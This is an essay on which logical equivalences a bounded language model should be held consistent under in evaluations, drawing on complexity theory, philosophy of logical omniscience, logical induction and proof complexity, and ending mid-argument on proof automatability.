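# Which logical equivalences a bounded model should be held consistent under

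## What consistency under logical equivalence means, and why it cannot be demanded in full

Two statements are logically equivalent when they are true in exactly the same possible cases. For example, "if it rains, the ground is wet" is equivalent to its contrapositive, "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining", and most people see this after a moment's thought. Other equivalences are much harder to recognise. A shop's staff rota might involve 600 yes-or-no facts and 2,600 conditions on them, each of the form "Ann works Monday, or Ben works Monday, or the shop is closed on Monday". If no possible rota meets all the conditions at once, the formula that joins them with "and" is false in every case. It is then logically equivalent to "Ann works Monday and Ann does not work Monday", which is also false in every case. Finding out that no rota works takes a search, possibly an enormous one.

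A consistency evaluation compares a model's answers to related questions. One kind asks a language model both questions in an equivalence pair (two logically equivalent versions of a question) and penalizes the model if its answers differ. This is appealing partly because the tester needs no answer key. If a model affirms the first rain sentence and denies the second, at least one answer is wrong, whether or not the ground gets wet. Agreement proves less, since a model that answers "yes" to every question also passes. But every real model is a bounded model, meaning it has limited computation for each answer, and whatever the limit, some equivalences take more computation than that to establish.

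### Truth tables

Propositional logic builds formulas out of letters such as p and q, which stand for statements that are either true or false, and a few connectives. "Not p", written ¬p, is true when p is false. "p and q" is true when both parts are true, and "p or q" when at least one is. "If p then q", written p→q, is false in a single case, the one where p is true and q is false. A truth table lists every combination of true and false for the letters, one to a row, and works out the formula on each. With p for "it rains" and q for "the ground is wet", the rain pair comes out like this:

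| p | q | p→q | ¬q | ¬p | ¬q→¬p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | false | false | true |
| true | false | false | true | false | false |
| false | true | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | true | true | true | true |

The columns for p→q and ¬q→¬p agree in all four rows, so the two formulas are logically equivalent. For propositional formulas, each "possible case" is a row of the table, and equivalence means agreement in every row. The converse, q→p ("if the ground is wet, it is raining"), differs from p→q in the third row, where it is not raining but someone has left a sprinkler on. In that row p→q is true and q→p is false. One such row is enough to show that two formulas are not equivalent.

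In the table, "if" means only p→q. Everyday English conditionals often suggest more, such as that the rain causes the wetness, so a tester who writes pairs in ordinary prose should check that the wording supports the truth-table reading.

### P, NP and coNP

A truth table can always check equivalence, but it soon becomes useless because each new letter doubles the number of rows. Two letters give 4 rows, twenty give about a million, and the 600 facts of the rota give $2^{600}$, a number with 181 digits. A method whose running time grows like this takes exponential time. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, explains that a method takes polynomial time if the time to solve a problem with n objects grows no faster than $n^k$ for some constant k. If n is 600 and k is 3, that is 216 million steps, which a laptop can do in about a second.

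P is the class of problems that some method solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems where a "yes" answer comes with evidence that someone can check in polynomial time, however hard the evidence was to find. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, illustrates the difference in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) with a request to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a given list of 300 names means looking up 44,850 friendships, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. coNP is the class of problems where a "no" answer comes with quickly checkable evidence. "Is there no such group of 300?" is a coNP question, because a single group proves that the answer is "no". If there is no such group, it is unclear what evidence anyone could show to prove it.

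Equivalence of propositional formulas is asymmetric in the same way. To show that two formulas are not equivalent, it is enough to give one row of the truth table on which their values differ, and anyone can check it by evaluating both formulas on that row. But it is an open question whether any proof system has a short proof for every true equivalence.

So the problem belongs to coNP. It is also coNP-complete, which means that every other coNP problem translates into it in polynomial time, and a fast method for equivalence would give a fast method for all of them. The proof uses satisfiability, the question of whether a formula is true in at least one row. A satisfiable formula is "not equivalent to false", in the wording of Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), and deciding satisfiability is NP-complete even for formulas built like the rota, with groups of "or" joined by "and".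 A fast test for equivalence would therefore settle any satisfiability question, by comparing the formula with "p and not p" and reversing the answer. Validity, or truth in every row, is also coNP-complete, as Halpern and Pucella note in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (2007). Two formulas are equivalent exactly when "the first if and only if the second" is valid.

Whether any of this rules out a fast method depends on whether P equals NP, which Fortnow and Quanta Magazine both described as unsolved on 3 December 2026. If P did equal NP, it would also equal coNP, and some polynomial-time procedure would decide every propositional pair. Fortnow believes that the classes differ and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. He also points out in Computational Complexity that P = NP might hold with an algorithm too slow to use, while P ≠ NP could coexist with software that works well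 on the problems people care about. This matters more to a tester than whether P equals NP. CoNP-completeness concerns the worst cases, so it does not make any particular pair hard to decide, and the contrapositive is trivial to check whether or not P equals NP.

What is known about the worst pairs changed in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, on which many researchers had relied. The hypothesis holds that for formulas like the rota, with three terms to a condition, every method for deciding satisfiability needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant c above zero. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) has an exponent that eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, and OpenAI's, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), handles conditions of any fixed length. The result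 carries over to equivalence because two lists of conditions are equivalent when no row satisfies one list while breaking a condition of the other, and each of those checks is a satisfiability question.

For anyone writing a test, though, the computation required stays the same. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien found that even the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best bound is an exhaustive search on inputs below $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer's memory could hold a larger input. Fortnow concludes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the technique used in today's practical solvers. Testers should, however, stop citing the exponential-time hypothesis as the reason a pair is hard.

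### Equivalence in first-order logic

First-order logic adds "for every" and "there is", along with letters for properties and relations. Mathematicians could write out their theorems in full in roughly this language. Truth tables don't cover it, because a possible case is now a domain of objects with properties and relations assigned to them, and the domain may be infinite.

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no algorithm can decide which first-order sentences are valid. Turing's proof uses his result that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any given computer program, whether it ever stops. For any program one can write a first-order sentence that is valid exactly when the program stops, so an algorithm for validity would also solve the halting problem. Logical equivalence is undecidable too, because a sentence is valid exactly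 when it is equivalent to a trivial truth such as "everything is identical to itself". This means that no method can always finish with the right answer about whether two sentences are equivalent, however much time it is given.

In first-order logic, the asymmetry is also reversed. If two first-order sentences are equivalent, a finite proof exists, and a systematic search through all possible proofs will find it. If they are not equivalent, the search may run for ever, and the sentences may differ only in an infinite domain, which nobody can write out row by row. There is also no computable limit on the length of the proof, given the length of the sentences, because such a limit would turn the search into a decision procedure, and none exists. This is a fact about the general problem, and individual cases can be easy. A child can see that "Not every bird flies" and "some bird does not fly"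 are equivalent.

### Logical omniscience

Suppose a reasoner treated every pair of logically equivalent sentences alike. Every theorem of logic, such as "It is raining or it is not raining", is true in every possible case, so all theorems of logic are equivalent. A reasoner who accepted one would therefore have to accept all of them at once, however long they were.

This applies to major mathematical results as well as logic puzzles. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses finitely many axioms; call them A. The sentence "if A, then Fermat's Last Theorem" is then a theorem of logic, equivalent to the remark about rain, and a fully consistent reasoner would have accepted it centuries before anybody found the proof. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, uses Fermat's theorem to argue against the idea that deduction never tells anyone anything new, since mathematicians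 plainly learned something from the first proof. The Riemann hypothesis, proved in November 2026, is a more recent example. A tester in 2025 could not have put the corresponding pair on a test, because nobody yet knew that the two sentences were equivalent.

The idealisation that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows is what philosophers call logical omniscience. It is built into the standard model of knowledge, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka published in 1962. In that model, an agent knows a statement when it is true in every possible world that the agent's knowledge leaves open. Someone who sees rain, for example, rules out the worlds where it is dry. Equivalent statements are true in the same worlds, so an agent in this model who knows one also knows the other.

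Consistency under equivalence is only one of seven closure conditions that Jago lists under the name of omniscience, but it needs very little help to produce the rest. Suppose p entails q, and an agent knows p. Then p is logically equivalent to "p and q", so a consistent agent also knows "p and q". If the agent can also infer q from "p and q", it knows q. An evaluation that penalised every inconsistent pair equally would therefore in effect mark models against omniscience.

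A model can meet the demand with little computation by fixing "true" or "false" for every letter in advance and evaluating every formula on that one row of the truth table. Equivalent formulas agree on every row, so the answers never clash. Every theorem of propositional logic comes out true, and the work grows only in proportion to the length of the formula. But the model has to invent answers to questions such as whether Ann works on Monday. In Hintikka's terms, it leaves only one world open. Consistency becomes hard again when the model must also mark what it cannot tell. Suppose it accepts "p or not p", rejects "p and not p", and answers "cannot tell" to every formula that is true in some rows and false in others. Consistency then obliges it to accept exactly the valid formulas, which means solving a coNP-complete problem. Consistency therefore takes little computation for questions about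 a fully described situation, but is hard for questions about what must or could be true.

Hintikka's model treats every lapse from logical omniscience as impossible. Logicians have also modeled agents who fall short of omniscience, but these models allow too much. Halpern and Pucella review four approaches, of which the closest to a bounded model is algorithmic knowledge, where an agent knows a formula when its algorithm returns "Yes" on it. They restate a theorem that each approach, in its most permissive form, can represent an agent who knows exactly the formulas in any given finite set. Such an agent can know "p and q" without knowing "q and p". A framework this permissive can describe every lapse, but it gives no grounds for calling any of them a fault.

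A usable standard has to require some consistency without requiring all of it. A model that affirms the rain sentence and denies its contrapositive has made an error that a few steps of work would have caught. A model that rejects the short rota formula and answers "cannot tell" to the long one may have done as well as its computation allowed, and philosophers disagree over whether omniscience is still a fair ideal for it. Anyone who designs or judges a consistency evaluation has to decide which pairs should count against a model, and how much.

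## Whether a costly equivalence should be excused

A shop manager gives a language model 2,600 conditions for a rota and asks whether any rota could meet them all. None can, but the model answers "yes". In a separate conversation, the manager asks whether Ann could both work on Monday and not work on Monday, and the model answers "no". The combined conditions and the statement about Ann are logically equivalent because neither can be satisfied, so the model's answers conflict. Whether the conflict should lower the model's score depends on what the score is meant to measure.

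One purpose of testing is to judge rationality, meaning how well the model reasoned with the computation it had. Spotting this equivalence may have taken more search than the model could do, which gives the tester a reason to excuse the model for missing it. Another purpose is to measure ability, meaning which equivalences the model can recognise, and leaving out the hard ones would hide the limits of that ability. A third purpose is to help users decide how far to rely on the model's answers. The manager who believes the "yes" will waste an afternoon looking for a rota that does not exist, however hard the mistake was to avoid.

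Logicians face a similar choice when they model reasoners. Halpern and Pucella hold that the best way to model an agent who is not logically omniscient depends on the application. One of their examples is computer security, where an analyst may want to reason about attackers who cannot factor a large number. If the analyst assumed the attackers were logically omniscient, every code that relies on factoring being hard would count as broken.

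### The case against excuses

If a model gives opposite answers to an equivalence pair, one of the two answers is wrong, however hard the equivalence was to notice. The rate of opposite answers therefore sets a lower bound on the error rate. If a model gives opposite answers on 12% of pairs, at least 6% of its answers are wrong. The true figure may be higher, since a model can also give the same wrong answer twice.

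This argument doesn't apply to a model that answers "no" to the question about Ann and "cannot tell" to the question about the rota. Neither answer is false, but the model has failed to draw a conclusion that follows. Some philosophers regard even that as a defect of reasoning.

David Christensen defends logical omniscience as an ideal in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004). Smithies discusses one of his examples in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*. Kelly knows that a grizzly cub is close by and that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, but she never connects the two facts. Cherry also knows the general fact about cubs, but doesn't know that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, yet only Kelly has reasoned badly. Christensen takes this to show that the ordinary idea of rationality already separates lapses of logic from ignorance of fact. A reasoner who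 eliminated every lapse like Kelly's would be logically omniscient, and Christensen calls logical omniscience the "limiting case of one of the basic ingredients of good thinking".

The argument is weakest in the step from Kelly to the limit, because Kelly's inference takes only a moment and her case doesn't show that someone who misses a proof of a million lines has failed in the same way. In a related objection from 1993, which Smithies quotes, Richard Foley argued that knowing all the empirical facts is also an ideal people can approach more or less closely, but nobody calls every gap in their empirical knowledge irrational.

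Smithies replies with a thought experiment about a demon. If the demon feeds someone false sense experiences, that person is mistaken but still rational, whereas making contradictions seem true to them damages their rationality. Smithies allows that one might doubt how far we can rely on such intuitions. The intuitions are also about elementary logic, so they support faulting a model for missing the contrapositive much better than for missing the rota equivalence.

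Neither philosopher thinks that anyone could meet the ideal. Christensen replies to this objection that "we need not grade on effort", and Smithies compares rationality with chess, where some play is clearly better even though perfect play may be out of human reach. Smithies distinguishes two senses of "ought". In the thin sense, a reasoner ought to meet the ideal whether or not it can, much as a juggler ought to keep the balls in the air. In the thick sense, which is tied to praise and blame, a reasoner ought only to come as close as its capacities allow. A model that misses the rota equivalence falls short in the thin sense, but it may be blameless in the thick sense.

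Smithies also warns against judging how close someone is to the ideal by their beliefs alone. He imagines a list of 50 theorems and 50 "anti-theorems", so complicated that the reader can only guess which are which. By ordinary standards, the reasonable response is to be 50% confident in each. A reader who guessed them all correctly would have beliefs closer to the ideal, but would have reached them by bad reasoning.

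Similarly, a model that tosses a coin for each question in an equivalence pair agrees with itself on half the pairs, on average. So even a tester who shares Christensen's ideal should not treat raw agreement as a sign of good reasoning on pairs whose equivalence takes a lot of computation to recognize. If the test accepts only "yes" or "no", a model that cannot tell has no reasonable answer to give.

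### The case for excuses

In *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967), Hacking considers someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the standard theory of probability, that person would have to compute the digit, which is wasteful if the computation costs more than the prize.

The trouble comes from the rule that a statement can never be more probable than something it implies. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) give an example in *Logical Induction*. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. They list Hacking among those who would relax the rule until someone has proved the implication, but object that this does not specify what probability to assign before the proof.

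Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, argues from the fact that every human being has limited memory and time, which he calls the finitary predicament. Even a creature that could use the resources of the whole galaxy until the heat death of the universe would be in this predicament. In his view, a reasoner ought to make an inference only if it is sound, feasible for that reasoner, and apparently useful given what the reasoner believes and wants. Someone who misses an inference that would take longer than the universe has left is therefore not irrational.

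Cherniak illustrates easy and hard inferences with two cases that happen to be equivalence pairs. The easy one is the contrapositive. The hard one, put into everyday words, goes from "there is someone such that, if that person pays, everybody gets in" to "if everybody pays, everybody gets in". It is not obvious that these are equivalent, but they are, in any group with at least one member:

- Suppose the first sentence is true. If everybody pays, then the special person pays, so everybody gets in.
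- Suppose the second sentence is true. If somebody does not pay, that person can serve as the special one, because an "if" with a false first part counts as true. If everybody pays, everybody gets in, and anyone will serve.

Cherniak bases feasibility on the reasoner's psychology, in particular on which inferences people find easy and how their memory works. A tester of language models can't simply copy this, because what is difficult for people may be a poor guide to what is difficult for a model. Judging feasibility by the model's own results would be circular, because every failure would count as evidence that the inference was infeasible and would therefore be excused. The tester needs to fix a measure of difficulty before the model answers.

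His remarks on memory are easier to apply. He holds people to a stricter standard for beliefs they are considering at the same moment. It would be strange for a trumpeter to think at once that playing angers the landlord and that she is playing now, yet fail to see what follows. It is less strange if she never has the two thoughts together. A model given both members of a pair in one conversation is like the trumpeter who has both thoughts at once. If it is given them in separate conversations, it has no record of its earlier answer, and inconsistent answers are a less serious lapse.

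Gilbert Harman argues in *Change in View* (1986) that the fact that p implies q does not by itself oblige someone who believes p to believe q, because any belief implies endless trivialities and a sensible person does not clutter the mind with them. This counts against omniscience as a rule about what to believe, but it is a poor excuse in a consistency evaluation, because the tester has already asked the question and the model does not have to decide whether the answer is worth having. Cherniak's condition of usefulness matters little for the same reason, so an excuse has to rest on feasibility.

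Skipper goes further and rejects the ideal. He considers an agent who never errs in logic but receives evidence that casts doubt on her logical beliefs. According to an influential argument, it would be dogmatic of her to ignore that evidence. Skipper argues from this that logical omniscience can conflict with the duty to fit one's beliefs to the evidence. Smithies would reply that the logical facts still justify her beliefs, and that the evidence only stops her from making proper use of that justification.

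A tester can leave this dispute open. Thorstad (2023) defends a theory of bounded rationality but says he is not arguing against the need for ideal epistemology. Neither Smithies nor Cherniak would blame a model for missing an inference beyond its capacity, though they disagree about the ideal and about whether to call the failure irrational.

### How cheap steps add up to omniscience

A consistency requirement with no exceptions applies even to pairs whose equivalence takes a lot of computation to establish. It therefore rules out the obvious compromise of excusing those pairs and requiring consistency only on the rest.

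Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, give the argument as it applies to beliefs. They fix a set of inference rules and a number n, and call a consequence trivial if at most n applications of the rules reach it. Suppose that an agent believes every trivial consequence of its beliefs, and that the rules lead from those beliefs to a conclusion q through intermediate lines q₁, q₂ and so on. The agent believes q₁, because one application reaches it. One more application reaches q₂, so the agent believes that too, and the same reasoning applies at each step up to q, however long the proof is. This holds even when n = 1. If the rules can prove every logical consequence, the agent is logically omniscient.

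For equivalence pairs, the chain consists of rewritten versions of a formula. The contrapositive takes four steps:

| Formula | Change from the line above |
|---|---|
| p→q | starting point |
| ¬p or q | replace "if" with "or" |
| q or ¬p | swap the order |
| ¬¬q or ¬p | add a double negation |
| ¬q→¬p | replace "or" with "if" |

If a model gives the same answer to every two neighbouring lines in a chain, it gives the same answer to the first line and the last. A small set of rewriting rules like these can connect any two equivalent propositional formulas, so a chain runs from the 2,600 rota conditions to the sentence about Ann, although it may have more lines than anyone could write down. A tester who requires agreement on every one-step pair therefore requires it on this pair too. Answering from one invented row of the truth table would not help, because the question is whether any row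 makes the formula true.

The argument assumes that the requirement has no exceptions. Suppose a model gives inconsistent answers on 1% of one-step pairs. Its answers to the two ends of a chain can differ only if its answers to some neighbouring lines differ, so the chance that the ends differ is at most the sum of the chances for the separate steps. That bound is 4% for the four steps above, but 100% for a chain of a hundred steps, which is no constraint. A tester who allows a small rate of inconsistency on one-step pairs can therefore require a great deal of consistency there without requiring any on remote pairs. Cherniak allows similar exceptions. He requires a believer to make some of the useful inferences and remove some of the inconsistencies, but not all.

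### Limits on steps, proofs and time

Duc (2001), in *Logical omniscience vs. logical ignorance*, doubts that anyone can draw a sharp line between simple and complicated inferences. One could count proof steps, but the count depends on the proof system. One could also allow only conclusions built from parts of the premises, but many theorems that meet this condition are far from obvious. Duc also thinks it is a mistake to weaken agents by taking away rules, since an agent without some basic rule may be unable to draw even elementary conclusions. He would leave agents all their rules and limit how many times they can apply them.

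Bjerring and Skipper make a related change to the idea of competence. They require only that an agent can answer "yes" at once when asked about any trivial consequence of its beliefs. The question prompts the inference, and the agent moves to a new state of belief that includes the conclusion. The agent need not already believe consequences that nobody has asked about, so the chain doesn't start by itself.

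A questioner could still lead the agent along the chain by asking about q₁, then q₂, and so on, because each answer becomes a new starting point, one step away from the next. To prevent this, the steps have to draw on a shared budget. *Steps out of Logical Omniscience* (Solaki, 2017) breaks reasoning into steps and develops a quantitative system that accounts for the resources they consume. If every step uses up part of a fixed budget, the resources an equivalence requires are the total for the route between the two statements, and a long enough route exceeds the budget even when every step is easy.

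This works for a reasoner who starts from an answer it has already given. But for many equivalence pairs, the model gets each question in a separate conversation with a fresh computation budget. The tester is then comparing two independent computations, and requiring them to match on every pair whose equivalence takes little computation to check would start the chain again. The tester can avoid this by setting an acceptable rate of disagreement, or by showing the model its first answer when asking the second question.

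Artemov and Kuznets, in *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem* (2009), define omniscience by the work needed to back up a claim to knowledge. Their tests apply to a whole system of logic that describes an agent. Let A be the assertion that the agent knows F, and let |A| be its length. There are two tests:

- **Logical Omniscience Test.** The system passes if there is a polynomial P such that, for every valid assertion A, F has a proof of size at most P(|A|).
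- **Strong Logical Omniscience Test.** The system passes if some deterministic algorithm can find a proof of F, for every valid assertion A, in time polynomial in |A|.

A system that passes describes an agent who is *not* logically omniscient. The first test depends only on the length of the proof, while the strong test also depends on the time needed to find it.

Artemov and Kuznets show that the standard logics of knowledge, built on Hintikka's model, fail both tests if the usual beliefs about complexity are right. In these logics, "the agent knows F" is only one symbol longer than F. A system that passed the first test would therefore have a short proof of every valid propositional formula. Validity would then be in NP, and since it is coNP-complete, NP would equal coNP. If a system passed the strong test, P would equal NP.

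Justification logics pass the test because an assertion that F is known must include a reason, t, which works as a condensed record of a proof of F. If F is hard to prove, t is long, which makes the assertion longer and gives the algorithm more time to reconstruct the proof.

The tests can't sort individual pairs by how much computation they require, because they concern how that computation grows over infinitely many assertions. For any finite list of provable formulas, some polynomial is large enough to cover all the proofs. Even an infinite family that passes may need more computation than any model has. But the treatment of reasons suggests asking a model for a proof when it claims an equivalence that takes a lot of computation to establish. A model that produces one has shown more than a model that happened to answer "yes" twice.

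### The logical induction criterion

Replacing yes-or-no beliefs with probabilities does not remove the problem. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, observe that some attempts to remove logical omniscience from probability theory only replace it with another logical idealisation. Garrabrant and colleagues' proposal is unusual because it takes account of computation without fixing a number of steps.

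"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Each sentence has a share that pays $1 if true and nothing if false. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 40% on day n, anyone can buy shares from it or sell shares to it for 40 cents each that day. A slow deductive process publishes theorems day by day, and the reasoner tries to set good prices before the theorems arrive.

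A trader is a strategy for choosing which shares to buy and sell each day, given the prices so far. An efficient trader can be defined as one that computes its day-n orders in time polynomial in n. Each day, a trader's gains and losses are judged under every assignment of true and false to sentences that is compatible, by truth-table reasoning, with the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if its losses under these assignments never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. The logical induction criterion is met when no efficient trader exploits the market. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, gives the main theorem that for any deductive process, some computable sequence of beliefs meets the criterion.

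If the reasoner prices one of two equivalent sentences at 40 cents and the other at 60, a trader can buy the first and sell the second, and it keeps the 20-cent difference because both shares eventually pay the same. Until the deductive process establishes the equivalence, however, the trader has to allow for the possibility that only the second sentence is true, in which case it would owe a dollar and be down 80 cents. It can limit this risk by waiting for one equivalence to be established before betting on another. If gaps of this size keep appearing in pairs that the trader can generate efficiently, its profits grow without limit while its losses stay bounded. A reasoner that meets the criterion must therefore close such gaps in the long run.

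Whether a gap between the probabilities of equivalent sentences is excused depends on what traders can compute, and there is no fixed number of steps beyond which the gap stops mattering. A trader's time limit grows with the day n, so traders can later find patterns that they couldn't find on the early days. Roughly speaking, the gap is excused until traders can find the pattern, which takes longer for harder patterns.

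The pairs must be quick to generate, but proving each equivalence can take much longer. Garrabrant and colleagues show that their reasoner learns patterns that can be written down in polynomial time, often long before it has the resources to check the individual statements. A tester whose program scrambles formulas into equivalent ones plays the role of the trader in their theory. On this standard, a reasoner should eventually give both formulas in each pair about the same probability, even if the shortest proofs are long. The theory also supplies a probability to use in the meantime, which Hacking's proposal lacked. If late digits of π are hard to predict, the reasoner learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that the nth digit is a 7.

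None of this has to happen by any particular day. The reasoner can lose only a finite amount from a finite number of bad prices, and exploitation requires unlimited gains. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing the prices on finitely many days does not affect whether a reasoner meets the criterion. A consistency evaluation collects finitely many answers, so no result could show that a model meets or violates the criterion.

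A reasoner could be consistent in the limit and still be certain, until a program finishes running, both that the program will output 0 and that it will output 1. "Logical Induction" therefore also aims for approximate consistency at finite times, but its algorithm achieves this only with poor bounds on how long it takes. The paper calls the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A tester can still borrow the idea of asking how much a trader with limited computation could win from a model's answers. When those answers are probabilities, this is one way to measure how incoherent they are.

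### What to count for each purpose

If the score is meant to measure ability, every pair counts, including those that take a lot of computation to check. The tester should report results for these pairs separately from those that take little, because one overall figure depends heavily on how many of each the test contains. To catch a model that always says "yes", the test also needs questions with known answers, or some pairs that look equivalent but are not, such as a conditional and its converse.

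For a score about reliance, the important choice is which pairs to include, and they should resemble what users ask. A shop that checks one large rota a year can tolerate a model that fails on hard equivalences, but a chip designer who needs to know whether two circuits always give the same output can't. This score should not excuse a contradiction because the equivalence takes a lot of computation to check, or because the model sometimes answers the identical question differently. The user still has a wrong answer in either case. A reply of "cannot tell" does less harm, because it warns the user to check some other way, so the tester should count it separately from errors.

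Only a score that measures rationality should allow excuses, and the tester has to set their terms beforehand by stating how much computation the model has and determining how much each pair requires, independently of the results. The tester then has to decide how much weight to give each failure. A model should also be excused more readily for answering "cannot tell" than for answering confidently. The model answered the manager that a rota existed without having found one. It may not have had enough computation to discover that the conditions were impossible to meet, but it could have answered "cannot tell".

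An excuse can also stop applying. If the tester gives the model a proof that no rota works, the model only has to check the proof, not search for one. Whether it can do so within its limits depends on how long the proof is.

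## Measuring cost by the length of a proof

One way to measure the difficulty of an equivalence is by the length of its shortest proof. Proving that a conditional is equivalent to its contrapositive takes a few lines, while proving that no rota meets the shop's 2,600 conditions might take millions. But the length depends on which steps the proof may use, and for some equivalences a richer set of rules shortens the proof from exponential to polynomial length.

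### Proof systems

Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow published the standard definition of a proof system in 1979, and Lu, Santhanam and Tzameret restate it in *AC0[p]-Frege Cannot Efficiently Prove That Constant-Depth Algebraic Circuit Lower Bounds Are Hard*. A proof system for propositional logic is a polynomial-time procedure that takes a formula and a string of symbols and accepts or rejects the string. It must accept at least one string for every valid formula and none for any other formula. An accepted string is a proof of the formula, and the length of the shortest one is the formula's proof size in that system.

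Checking a proof has to be fast relative to its length, but a proof can be any length. Even a full truth table counts as a proof, because a checker can go through it row by row in time proportional to its size. For the rota, the table would have $2^{600}$ rows.

Cook and Reckhow proved that some proof system gives every valid formula a proof of polynomial size if and only if NP equals coNP. Since nobody knows whether the two classes are equal, researchers study particular systems one at a time.

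### Turning an equivalence into a refutation

One way to prove that two formulas are equivalent is to assume that they have different truth values in some row of the truth table and derive a contradiction. This derivation is called a refutation.

Resolution is the simplest widely studied system for refutations. It works on clauses, which are letters and negated letters joined by "or", like each of the shop's conditions. Its only rule derives "C or D" from "C or x" and "D or not x". The rule is safe because C must hold if x is false, and D must hold if x is true. A refutation ends with the empty clause, which has no terms and so is false in every row.

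Suppose a very small shop has four conditions for Monday. Resolution refutes them in three derived lines:

| Line | Clause | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ann works or Ben works | condition |
| B | Ann does not work or Ben works | condition |
| C | Ben does not work or Cal works | condition |
| D | Cal does not work | condition |
| 1 | Ben works | A and B |
| 2 | Cal works | 1 and C |
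| 3 | the empty clause | 2 and D |

The conditions joined by "and" are therefore equivalent to "Ann works and Ann does not work".

To prove the contrapositive equivalence, we assume that p→q is true and ¬q→¬p is false. The first assumption gives the clause "¬p or q", and the second gives the clauses "p" and "¬q". Resolution derives "q" from "¬p or q" and "p", then the empty clause from "q" and "¬q". Assuming instead that p→q is false and ¬q→¬p is true gives the same three clauses, so the same two derived lines prove both directions. The rewriting rules in the previous section took four steps to prove this equivalence.

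Longer formulas may first need to be converted to clause form. The usual method gives each part of the formula a new letter and adds a few clauses that make the letter true exactly when that part is. This lengthens the formula by at most a constant factor. In the big rota pair, the sentence about Ann is false in every row, so we only have to rule out a row that satisfies all 2,600 conditions. The cost of the pair is therefore the length of a refutation of those conditions.

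### Frege and extended Frege systems

A Frege system is the kind of calculus most logic textbooks start with. *Propositional proof complexity* (Razborov, 2023) describes it as a finite list of axiom patterns, such as "A or not A", and rules such as "from A and 'if A then B', infer B". Any formula can stand in for A and B, so a line of the proof can be any formula, not just a clause as in resolution.

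Axioms and rules vary between textbooks, but Reckhow proved that this changes proof length at most polynomially. A program can translate a proof in one Frege system into a proof in any other in polynomial time.

An extended Frege system also allows a proof to abbreviate a formula with a new letter at any point and use that letter from then on, including in later abbreviations. Writing such a letter out in full can produce an enormous formula, because each abbreviation may contain several copies of the one before.

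The length of a proof also depends on whether it can use an intermediate result more than once. If it can't, it has to repeat the derivation each time, which can make it exponentially longer in weak systems. Razborov notes that for Frege systems the difference is only polynomial.

### Eleven pigeons in ten holes

The pigeonhole principle states that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two pigeons. To express it for 11 pigeons and 10 holes, use one letter for each statement of the form "pigeon i is in hole j". That makes 11 × 10 = 110 letters. The clauses describe an arrangement that cannot exist:

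- Every pigeon is in some hole. This takes 11 clauses, one for each pigeon.
- No two pigeons share a hole. There are 55 pairs of pigeons and 10 holes, so this takes 550 clauses.

All 561 clauses joined by "and" are equivalent to "p and not p". A person can work this out at once by counting, and so can a model if the question is about 11 employees who each want their own locker when there are only 10.

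Armin Haken proved in 1985 that even the shortest resolution refutations of the pigeonhole clauses grow exponentially with the number of holes. Sam Buss showed in 1987 that Frege systems have polynomial-size refutations of the same clauses. These use formulas that count the pigeons in the holes, which resolution has no short way to do.

Cook and Reckhow had already found a polynomial-size argument in extended Frege, which works by removing one pigeon and one hole at a time. To go from 11 pigeons and 10 holes to 10 pigeons and 9 holes, take away pigeon 11 and hole 10. If some other pigeon was in hole 10, move it to the hole that pigeon 11 has just left. In symbols, the new letter for "pigeon i is in hole j" abbreviates

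"i was in j, or (i was in hole 10 and pigeon 11 was in j)".

If the original arrangement obeyed all the clauses, so does the new one. After nine rounds, two pigeons and one hole remain, which directly contradicts the clauses. The argument introduces 330 new letters. Without abbreviations, each round replaces every letter with a formula containing three letters, so a single statement from the last round would contain $3^9$, or 19,683, of the original letters. Buss therefore needed a different argument for ordinary Frege systems.

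Between resolution and Frege are constant-depth Frege systems, which limit how many times a line can alternate between "and" and "or". The exponential lower bound holds for them too, as Razborov reports:

| System | What a line can be | Growth of the shortest pigeonhole refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | a clause | exponential |
| Constant-depth Frege | a formula with limited alternation | exponential |
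| Frege | any formula | polynomial |
| Extended Frege | any formula, with abbreviations | polynomial |

The proof length of an equivalence is defined only once the tester names a proof system. A tester who measures length in resolution would excuse a model for missing a large pigeonhole equivalence, but one who measures it in Frege proofs might not.

The length of the question is also a poor guide to proof length. With 10 holes, going from 11 pigeons to 20 raises the number of clauses from 561 to 1,920. But Razborov reports that with twice as many pigeons as holes, constant-depth Frege refutations no longer need exponential size and can grow only slightly faster than a polynomial.

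### Finding a proof and checking one

A short proof can be very hard to find. Maria Luisa Bonet, Toniann Pitassi and Ran Raz called a proof system automatable if some algorithm always finds a proof in time polynomial in the size of the shortest one. In 2019, Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved that resolution is not automatable unless P equals NP.

Arteche, Atserias and colleagues (2025), in *The Proof Analysis Problem*, explain the argument. For any set of clauses F, one can write a second set, Ref(F), which states that F has a resolution refutation of a certain polynomial size. There are two cases:

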